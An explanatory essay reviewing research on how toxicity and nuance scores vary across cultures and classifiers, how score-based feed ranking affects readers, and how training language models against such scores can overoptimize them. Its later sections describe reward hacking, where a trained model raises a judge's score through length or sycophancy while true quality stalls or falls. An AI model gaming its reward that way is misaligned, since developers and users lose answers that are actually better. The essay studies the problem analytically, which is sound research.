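For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. At least three people from each region rated each comment. Most raters from North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region found one comment about God's law and same-sex marriage offensive, but most raters from the other four regions did not.

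Individual examples like this are unreliable, because replacing one of the three raters can easily change the majority. The researchers measured disagreement between regions by the standard deviation of their majority votes, which averaged 0.47 for comments that mention social groups. If each region's verdict were a coin toss between yes and no, the average would be about 0.46. Better evidence for regional standards is that people agreed slightly more with others from their own region. In North America, agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.11 with other regions, on scales where 0 is chance. Region makes some difference, but most of the disagreement is within regions, at least on these comments, most of which the researchers selected to be contested.

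*XDecideBench* (2026) compares labels for matching versions of 200 texts in English and 37 other locales. Three local raters judged each version. On a five-level toxicity scale, the local label matched the English one 46% of the time, ranging from 23% for Slovak to 58% for Brazilian Portuguese. Local raters gave lower toxicity ratings on average. Agreement on self-harm was 98%, probably because most of the texts contained none. The disagreement on toxicity reflects different standards, changes in wording between versions, and chance differences between panels of three. Having a second English panel rate the same texts would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

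### When the instrument errs

Jigsaw found in its early tests that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Lucas Dixon and colleagues published this result in 2018 and traced it to training data in which words for some identities appeared mostly in toxic comments. No plausible difference in raters' standards would justify the score. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce the problem, which few commercial providers would have done.

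Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Raters labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told about the dialect. This suggests the classifiers had partly learned a misunderstanding of the dialect from their labels. The usual test on held-out labels would miss this error because those labels would contain it too. Filtering training data with such a classifier would also remove more text in the dialect.

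#### German and English

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with Perspective, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Translation might have softened the insults, so they used the same method on Italian tweets as a control, and those scores hardly changed. They report similar results from translating Italian tweets into German and English.

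A cutoff of 0.7 would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Over a range of cutoffs, the median increase in removals was 430%, or more than five times as many, not four times as the paper's summary suggests. The German scores also clustered oddly, with ten exact values accounting for over 10% of them. This points to a fault in the model rather than to greater rudeness among German speakers.

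The researchers also report that the gap was larger for tweets with higher German scores, with a correlation of 0.9. This correlation is less informative because the gap is the German score minus the English one. When most English scores are close to zero, the gap will correlate strongly with the German score whatever the cause of the gap.

#### Indian words in English sentences

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that Perspective scored some offensive text too low and some harmless text too high for toxicity. It gave 0.10 to a short English sentence containing a strong Hindi insult in Latin letters, and 0.97 to the same sentence with the English equivalent. It also gave 0.74 to "You are a Tamilian!" and 0.17 to "You are a Californian!" If both kinds of error were equally common, Indian and American tweets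 could have the same average score even if many individual scores were wrong.

These examples are single pairs of sentences, but the study also tested words systematically. The researchers searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. They put each word into 33 template sentences, grouped the words by how they changed the scores, and had local raters judge how offensive the words were. In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised scores, but raters found that group of words no more offensive than words that had little effect. Nigerian raters did find the corresponding group more offensive, so the researchers could not have identified the classifier's errors from a general list of harmless words.

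### The same sentence about seven groups

Language models that apply a written definition might make fewer such mistakes. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested this with HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. They filled each of 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four models from Chinese developers labelled every sentence as hateful or not and gave a short reason.

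All four looked excellent by the usual standard, with balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966 on the full test set. Wang and Song then calculated each group's excess error:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model labels template $t$ wrongly for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. If the model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women and subtracts one sixth from the sum for each other group.

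The miss rate for hateful sentences about women exceeded the rate for the same sentences about other groups by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash, 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.6 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Only MiniMax's difference was compatible with zero. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women (9.8%), which implies it missed about 1.5% of the same sentences about the other groups.

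#### The reasons the models gave

Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful because the sentence expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual". For "I really can't stand trans people like you", Hy4's stated reason was strong aversion to transgender people as a group. Wang and Song searched for set phrases in the models' reasons and found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, 9 of the 16 that DeepSeek missed and 4 of the 6 that GLM missed.

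The reasons add limited evidence because the prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model may have produced a reason to fit the label it had already given. "It's only personal" is an obvious reason for calling a hostile sentence not hateful, so the contrast in reasons could follow from the labels alone.

Swapping the group may also change a sentence's meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity, so a threat against "that woman" may be less clearly about a group. But this can't explain why Hy4 didn't label "Women are just so sickening" as hateful. The models also didn't consistently exempt personal abuse. All four labelled sentences such as "You are human garbage" as hateful, although HateCheck classifies them as non-hateful because they target no protected group.

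#### Adding a definition

Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither fall was statistically significant. Wang and Song conclude that the definition does not close the gap. However, DeepSeek's interval includes reductions of up to 4.1 points, so the definition may have helped that model considerably.

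The definition clearly changed how Hy4 treated immigrants. It mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. A developer who adds a definition should therefore check the groups it leaves out as well as those it names.

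#### A gap that came from the texts

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of these 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the error rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences between the texts. Flagging reclaimed slurs is still a problem for people who use them among themselves, but it is not the same as treating identical sentences differently depending on which group they mention.

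The templates are artificial and all in English, so these gaps may not appear in real posts or in other developers' models. But the method would work well for testing nuance scores. A developer could take an answer about voter ID that mentions the burden on poor voters, replace "poor" with "rural" or "elderly", and check whether the nuance score stays the same.

### Nuance, politeness and balance

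Nearly all these studies concern toxicity, offence or hate speech, and they don't show how much judgements of nuance vary between cultures. Some datasets come closer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, lists POPQUORN, which includes politeness but whose raters represent only the US population. PRISM includes people from many countries, but they rated answers in English, and for preference rather than nuance.

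In 1989, Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Juliane House compared requests by speakers of five languages and found that Argentinian Spanish speakers were the most direct and Australian English speakers the least. Similar norms could affect scores for political arguments, although the study compared only requests. "That is wrong, and here is why" may sound frank to one reader and rude to another. The second reader could also rate the argument's reasoning lower, because Perspective's definition of reasoning excludes disrespect.

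Balance also depends on local circumstances. A two-sided answer about voter ID in the United States would mention that some eligible voters lack the documents. In a country where every adult carries an identity card, that point matters little, and raters might find the answer oddly hesitant. They could rate it lower than Americans do even if both groups apply the same standard of balance.

The type of organisation that writes a text may also affect its score. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) compares language-model scores of concern about AI risks in public consultations with what organisations said in surveys. Business associations expressed more concern in the consultations than in the surveys, while for public authorities the difference was smaller or reversed. The text scores thus partly reflect how organisations present themselves in public. Similarly, a trade association's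 submission could score high for nuance because such documents are usually cautious, even if the association sees only one side.

### Keeping disagreement when training needs one number

The right remedy for a gap in scores depends on its cause. If the texts themselves differ, the scores need no correction. If the classifier is wrong, the developer should fix it, perhaps by adding German labels or Indian insults to the training data. If people hold different standards, it makes sense to preserve their disagreement, but reinforcement learning still requires a single reward for each answer.

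Suppose 80% of people belong to group 1 and 20% to group 2. Group 1 rates answer A at 0.9 for balance, group 2 rates it at 0.3, and both groups rate answer B at 0.7. The table shows how three ways of combining the ratings would affect ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reward | A | B | Effect on relative frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over people | 0.78 | 0.70 | Favours A by a factor of 2.2 |
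| Average over groups | 0.60 | 0.70 | Favours B by a factor of 2.7 |
| Lowest group rating | 0.30 | 0.70 | Favours B by a factor of 55 |

Each row uses the same data. With better measurement, the developer would still have to choose how much weight to give a minority.

One remedy is to keep the full spread of ratings instead of a majority label. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that scores reflect how much people agree and that developers document systematic disagreement. This requires more raters. The smaller DICES set has 36,400 usable ratings of 350 conversations, whereas five ratings per conversation would have required 1,750. Turning the ratings into a single reward also discards the spread, although developers could first use it to find the prompts where people disagree most and exclude them from training.

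Another option is to predict each group's ratings separately. This would let the developer compute any row of the table, but a person's demographic group is only a rough guide to their individual standards. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, choosing a separate cutoff for each person improved Perspective's accuracy by 86%, while choosing one for each demographic group improved it by only 22%. To tailor a reward to the user's group, the developer would also have to know or guess that group, which is intrusive, and the reward would often not match what the user wants. Davani and colleagues warn against using their regional results to define users' preferences.

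Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a third approach, called jury learning, in 2022. A model predicts how individual raters would judge a text, and the developer chooses the mix of raters whose predicted verdicts count. For a text about voter ID, a jury of twelve might include four people who had trouble getting an ID. This makes the choice of judges public and easy to change, but people who reject the jury's idea of balance have no reason to accept its verdict. Predictions will probably also be worst for the groups with the fewest ratings. If the reward is the majority verdict, an answer that satisfies eight jurors gets the same reward as one that satisfies all twelve, so training does not favor answers that also satisfy the other four.

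Local definitions of toxicity make the most allowance for communities' different standards. In *Redefining Toxicity*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) propose measuring a message's toxicity by the share of its replies that are negative, so that each community's own reactions set the standard. They collected about 400,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people often use African American English, which existing classifiers tend to misread. Their human-labelled test set has only 56 messages and 273 replies.

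The measure would probably handle friendly slang better than Perspective, but it doesn't distinguish rudeness from unpopularity. A polite comment in favour of voter ID could attract mostly negative replies on a left-wing forum, while an ethnic slur could pass without complaint on a racist one. Berezin and colleagues define toxicity as stress caused by breaking a community's norms, and say that bad news can cause stress without being toxic. Their formula counts only negative replies, so it can't distinguish these two sources of stress.

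A developer who used local definitions as rewards would have to validate a separate classifier for each community and could no longer compare scores across communities. The developer would also need to know which community each answer was for. When people from several communities read the same answer, the developer would again have to combine their standards into one score.

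## Whether high-scoring text has the effects it is valued for

Communities that disagree about what counts as toxic or balanced may still want similar things from a discussion, such as a better understanding of the issue or less dislike of their opponents. Developers promote nuance and calm language largely because they expect benefits like these. If text with high nuance scores doesn't benefit readers, either the score does not measure nuance or nuance does less good than developers expect.

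A success can also be ambiguous. If readers learn more about voter ID from high-scoring answers only because those answers are longer, a word count would pass the same test. Experiments on readers are therefore better evidence about whether a developer should use a score than about what the score measures, unless they rule out explanations such as length.

### Ranking the comments under a news article

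Saltz and colleagues tested three of Jigsaw's scores on 460 American news readers. Each reader looked at mock-ups of the comment sections under two *New York Times* articles, an opinion piece about politics and a list of New York restaurants. One group saw ten comments in the newspaper's own order, and the others saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. The table gives average ratings for the politics article.

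| Readers' rating | Newspaper's order | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| Informative | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| Interesting | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.59 |
| Likely to be hostile to a newcomer | 4.53 | 4.14 | 4.16 |

All the differences from the newspaper's order are statistically significant. Ranking by constructiveness raised trustworthiness and informativeness by about half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for changing which comments people see. Ranking by personal stories had no significant effect, and no ranking made readers significantly more likely to say they would come back.

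Constructiveness also made readers judge the commenters as friendlier towards Republican voters (2.62 against 2.24), but the study did not measure whether readers' own feelings towards either party changed.

The results for the restaurant article were different. Constructiveness raised informativeness from 2.98 to 3.33, but curiosity did not help, and readers who wanted recommendations complained that nobody was giving any information. Saltz and colleagues report that personal stories also helped, but the average they print (2.88) would be a decrease and is presumably a misprint. A developer who rewarded curiosity on every prompt might improve answers about politics but make those about restaurants more annoying.

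Many readers disliked long comments, especially in the constructiveness group, where comments were typically the longest. One reader found them "a little exhausting to read". Length may also explain part of the gain in informativeness, since no group saw equally long but less constructive comments.

Only one set of ten comments per article also represented each ranking, so one or two excellent comments could have made a large difference. More readers would be rating the same comments, so solving this problem would take more articles. The readers also rated how informative the comments were without taking a test of what they had learned, and people can feel well informed after reading something false.

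### Re-ranking real feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that changed the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarizing. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved polarizing posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds. Each of these two groups had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

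Participants who saw fewer polarizing posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals only just exclude zero, but the results support each other because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. While using the feed, people who saw fewer such posts also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 4). These differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

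This is good evidence that the flagged posts affect readers roughly as theory predicts, but weaker evidence that the eight features are responsible. The model flagged about a third of political posts, so moving them down probably also left less politics near the top of the feed. A control group in which the extension moved down random political posts would have separated the two explanations.

#### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

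A larger experiment used Jigsaw's scores directly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five ranking methods with the platforms' own on Facebook, X and Reddit, using a sample of 9,386 Americans over six months around the 2024 election. The main outcome was affective polarization, the difference between people's feelings about their own party and the other party. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark those significant at the 5% level.

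| Method | Change to the feed | Polarization | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts with high bridging scores | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down toxic and outraged posts | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
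| Add News | Adds posts from 95 news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Across all five methods, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by about 1.5 degrees, a change that on its own narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. About half of the fall in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which may not be what someone who wants better relations between opponents hopes for.

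There were no significant effects on empathy for the other party, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. The last result will disappoint anyone who promotes such text to improve understanding, although a quiz about recent headlines is a poor test of whether people understand a dispute.

Moving up posts with high bridging scores had no significant effect by itself. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.05 to 0.02, so it may have worked as well as the version that also moved toxic posts down, or not at all. The experiment gives some support for combining scores, but little for using the positive ones alone.

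Neither Stray and colleagues nor Saltz and colleagues tested the effect of Jigsaw's nuance score on readers. Saltz and colleagues left nuance out of their experiment. Stray and colleagues removed the nuance classifier from both rankings because, according to their supplement, it "ended up mostly picking up on comment length", which they blame on poor training data. Their main text still lists nuance among the qualities that the ranking promoted, so a reader who skipped the supplement could easily cite the study as evidence that nuanced posts reduce polarization.

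Small effects could still matter if a platform applied such a ranking to all its users for years. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if writers adapt to a new ranking by posting more constructively. Writers might also learn which phrases the classifier scores highly.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes another field experiment, with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky over eight weeks. One feed ranked constructive posts higher and ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower. After the election, its users enjoyed the platform more than users whose feed maximized engagement, and they judged more accurately how acceptable other people found toxic posts. Because the feed changed three things at once, the experiment cannot show how much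 the constructiveness score contributed.

### Whether toxic text drives people away

Under Perspective's definition, toxic text is likely to make some readers leave the discussion. If that were its main effect, hiding it should keep people on a platform for longer.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), a browser extension hid text that Detoxify scored above 0.3 from some of the 742 participants for six weeks. This removed 7% of the posts and comments those participants would have seen on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Their time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites. Their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

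Some of the lost time could reflect having less to read, because the extension hid nothing from the control group. But in a survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They did not necessarily enjoy reading the posts. There were signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but no such signs for posts that only contained swearing.

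Other evidence also links hostility to engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents attracted particularly many comments and angry reactions. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people angrier political posts than a chronological feed would have, and those posts made readers feel worse about the other side.

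People can also share fewer toxic posts simply because they see fewer posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform, in which random posts replaced the usual ranking. Toxic shares fell, but the paper attributes this more to users viewing fewer posts than to their becoming less inclined to share toxic ones.

Ranking toxic posts lower does not always reduce engagement. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving toxic posts down and bridging posts up reduced time on Facebook and Reddit but increased time on X by about half a minute a day, or roughly 16%. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time or likes, although The Decoder reports that participants in their study with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

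These studies also measure outcomes other than the one in the definition. Someone may leave an argument about voter ID because of an insult but keep scrolling for another hour, or may stay silent but read every reply. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same toxic text can repel some readers and engage others, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

#### When hiding toxic text does harm

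Acting on a toxicity score may do harm even when the score is accurate. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid posts and comments that Perspective scored above 0.33 in a six-week experiment with 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding a similar share of random posts had no such effect on mental health, so a thinner feed does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that toxic posts often come from people readers know or who share their politics, and that hiding the posts cuts readers off from those people.

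The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found practically no change in well-being when it moved toxic posts lower in the feed, with an interval of about −0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations. It used a different questionnaire, and users could still reach the posts by scrolling. The two results are compatible if the harm comes from removing posts altogether, but one experiment of each kind is not enough to be confident of that.

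### Readers of AI answers

Conversations with chatbots can change political attitudes more than the feed experiments did, at least briefly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes discussing environmental policy with GPT-4o, which played a typical supporter of the other party. Afterwards, their estimates of that party's views were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt 4.3 degrees warmer towards its supporters. Both figures are changes from answers given before the conversation, so being asked the same questions twice may have contributed. The instructions gave the chatbot a party but no particular positions, and the experiment did not compare more and less nuanced versions.

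A reputation for balance seems to help a chatbot correct false beliefs. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. This gives developers a practical reason to want balance, but a balanced tone would presumably also help a chatbot spread mistakes.

Desirable effects can also conflict. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave chatbots a party identity and had some take positions people would not expect from that party. It reports that these chatbots may reduce polarization, but that people trusted AI less after talking to them. Whether such answers pass the test depends on which of the two outcomes the developer chose.

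Trust is a doubtful measure of benefit. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. The hedges helped because some of the answers were wrong. Hedging about whether vaccines cause autism would also lower trust, but it would leave readers worse informed. The higher trust that Saltz and colleagues found is likewise a benefit only if the constructive comments were more reliable, which the researchers did not check.

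These experiments varied the chatbot's identity, its apparent bias or its expressions of doubt. None compared a nuanced answer with a less nuanced one that had the same facts, length and overall position. People's approval of two-sided answers cannot replace this comparison, since readers can approve of an answer without understanding the dispute any better.

### From choosing comments to writing answers

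Suppose 80 of the 100 highest-scoring human comments about voter ID state a real condition and 20 only sound balanced, and that only the first kind helps readers. Ranking by the score then works fairly well. But if both kinds score equally well and the vague kind is easier for the model being trained to produce, training could reverse the proportions to 20 and 80. The average score would stay the same, but the benefit to readers would fall by three quarters. Saltz and colleagues selected ten comments out of 1,317, but even selection that severe could not create a kind of comment that nobody had written.

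Readers also learn about other people from human comments. A thoughtful post by a Republican is evidence that some Republicans are thoughtful, which may be part of why better feeds make people warmer towards opponents. A model's answer about voter ID doesn't provide such evidence, even if it sounds considerate. In the experiment with GPT-4o, a simulated opponent had a similar effect, but the model was explicitly speaking for the other party, and the benefit depended on its portraying that party accurately.

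The evidence on hostility is the hardest to apply to chatbots, because several of the feed experiments worked at least partly by hiding or demoting hostile posts, and ordinary chatbot answers contain few insults. Lowering an inflammatory-language score from 0.05 to 0.01 may not benefit readers, and it could remove a blunt but accurate sentence. A person who asks a chatbot a question also wants something specific from it, like the readers who wanted to know where to eat.

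The experimental method does carry over. A developer could collect answers to the same political questions from a model before and after training on the score, show each reader one version at random, and test whether readers can explain both sides' reasons and answer factual questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two equal groups, the developer needs roughly $16/d^2$ readers in each. Detecting an improvement in understanding of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 readers per group, which would cost little compared with training a model. Detecting an effect as small as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's 0.027 would take about 22,000 per group with this simple design, so a developer would find it much harder to show a reduction in polarization.

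## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

An experiment on readers can establish whether training on a score helped them. A developer also needs some idea beforehand of how much of any rise in the score will be real improvement. The easiest case to work out is one without training, in which the model writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest nuance score.

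### Picking the best of sixteen answers

Suppose that nuance scores and true nuance both follow bell curves among a model's answers about voter ID, and that they correlate 0.6. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and call them $S$ and $Q$. Among answers with a given score $s$, the average nuance is then:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = 0.6\,s$$

The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the score and true nuance is 0.6, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the score by an average of 1.77 standard deviations and true nuance by 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06. A developer who assumed that nuance had risen as much as the score would overestimate the improvement by about two thirds. Roughly one in nine of the chosen answers would still be less nuanced than the model's average answer.

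With 1,000 answers to choose from, the figures would be 3.24 and 1.94, so nuance keeps rising as the number of answers grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that this always holds if the error is independent, normally distributed noise. When training makes answers worse, the cause must be something other than this kind of noise.

### When the policy can produce the error

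If a judge favours length or hedging, a policy can learn to use them to raise its score, because it can add them to any answer. It cannot learn a habit from random error, because whatever raised one answer's score by chance will not help with the next prompt. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true quality, noise, and biases towards features such as verbosity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias part while true quality stays level or falls.

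Suppose the score is $S = 0.6Q + 0.8L$, where $Q$ is nuance and $L$ is length, both measured in standard deviations and unrelated before training. The score still correlates 0.6 with nuance. Suppose also that unusual length makes an answer worse, so its overall quality is $Q - 0.1L^2$. An answer one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.1, while one five standard deviations longer loses 2.5. Hardly any answers are that long before training, so the score correlates 0.59 with overall quality, and a test on ordinary answers would not reveal the problem.

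Ideal training with a drift penalty raises nuance and length in proportion to their weights in the score. If the average score rises by $t$, nuance rises by $0.6t$ and length by $0.8t$, so overall quality changes by:

$$0.6t - 0.1(0.8t)^2 = 0.6t - 0.064t^2$$

| Rise in score | Rise in nuance | Rise in length | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.9 |
| 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 | +1.4 |
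| 9.4 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 12.0 | 7.2 | 9.6 | −2.0 |

Quality peaks when the score has risen by 4.7. To raise the score that far by selection, a developer would have to choose from several hundred thousand answers to each question. Training can go further because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, drift from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, but under selection it grew only with the logarithm of the number of answers to choose from.

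The example is probably too optimistic. It assumes that nuance is as easy to raise as length, but adding a paragraph is usually easier than finding a condition that matters.

### Overoptimization curves

Researchers knew about this problem before reward models became common. Gehrmann recounts that translation and summarization systems trained to maximize word overlap with a reference text produced disfluent text that scored well.

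Gao and colleagues measured how answer quality changes as training proceeds. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized GPT-3-style language models against the smaller reward models and checked the resulting answers with the gold model.

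They describe the gold score with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods. Their graphs plot the score, in standard deviations above the starting model's average, against $d$. The small reward model's score keeps rising with distance, while the gold score rises at first and later falls. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, for example, the best-of-$n$ formula peaks at 1.6 when $d = 4$ and returns to zero when $d = 8$. This curve has the same shape as the one in the length example, a steady gain minus a loss that grows with the square of the distance.

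The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised gold scores. The larger policy did not overoptimize more than the smaller one, although the researchers tested only two sizes.

For a quality like nuance, the main limitation is that the gold model's scores were treated as the truth, so the curves don't measure any gap between what raters label and what the developer wants. If raters mistake length for nuance, their ratings could keep rising while answers get worse.

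*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length is unlikely to be the only feature that such training exploits.

#### How far a given amount of data can take training

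Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely train with a given number of human comparisons. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. The argument resembles the best-of-16 calculation. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve averages at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. Letting the policy drift further than the comparisons support brings no more improvement and risks overoptimization.

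The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, small reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. The formula explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores (R²). A plain logarithm often fitted nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both formulas show sharply diminishing returns from extra comparisons. Under the square-root formula, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would increase the gain by about 3%.

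Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Their theory assumes that comparisons reflect true quality apart from random noise. More comparisons would not correct an error that all the raters share.

### Lowering toxicity scores

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind compared Perspective's scores with human ratings after reducing the toxicity of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed training documents that scored above a cutoff, filtered the model's output with a separate classifier, and steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote. All three methods favour text that a classifier scores as harmless, though none is reinforcement learning.

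Filtering lowered the scores. When the original model continued harmless prompts 25 times each, 44% of the prompts produced at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. With the strictest data filter and the output filter together, 1% did. Human raters also found the output less toxic, so a large part of the improvement was real.

After the strongest interventions, raters found most of the continuations that the classifier still scored above 0.75 harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5.

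This can happen even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose it flags 120 of a model's texts, of which 100 are toxic and 20 are harmless, and an intervention removes 95 of the toxic texts and 5 of the harmless ones. Errors then make up 15 of the 20 remaining flags, compared with 20 of 120 before. Lowering the score further would mostly mean removing harmless text.

#### What the model lost

The strictest filter kept 22% of the training documents, and the resulting model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size. Some of this decline may come from less varied training data, and training a model on a random 22% of the documents would show how much.

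The model's prediction error rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. It also rose more for text about actresses than for text about actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in English associated with white users. Having less data overall would not explain these differences. Raters noticed little change in grammar or coherence, so an ordinary check of writing quality would probably have missed the damage.

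The classifier's scores also differed between dialects in a way that human ratings did not. After filtering, the model produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of the tweet prompts in African American English and 14% of the other tweet prompts. Human ratings of toxicity were about equally low for both (0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Training for political consistency

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to treat political opposites alike without becoming evasive. They used topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues to make about 500 prompts that ask for one side of a case, such as how stricter gun control laws benefit public safety, and about 500 open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi".

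For the one-sided requests, a helpfulness judge rates each answer from 0 to 5. The reward rises from −4 for gibberish to 2 for an answer that argues the requested case with specific evidence and deals with strong objections. A refusal or an evasive two-sided answer gets −2 or −1.

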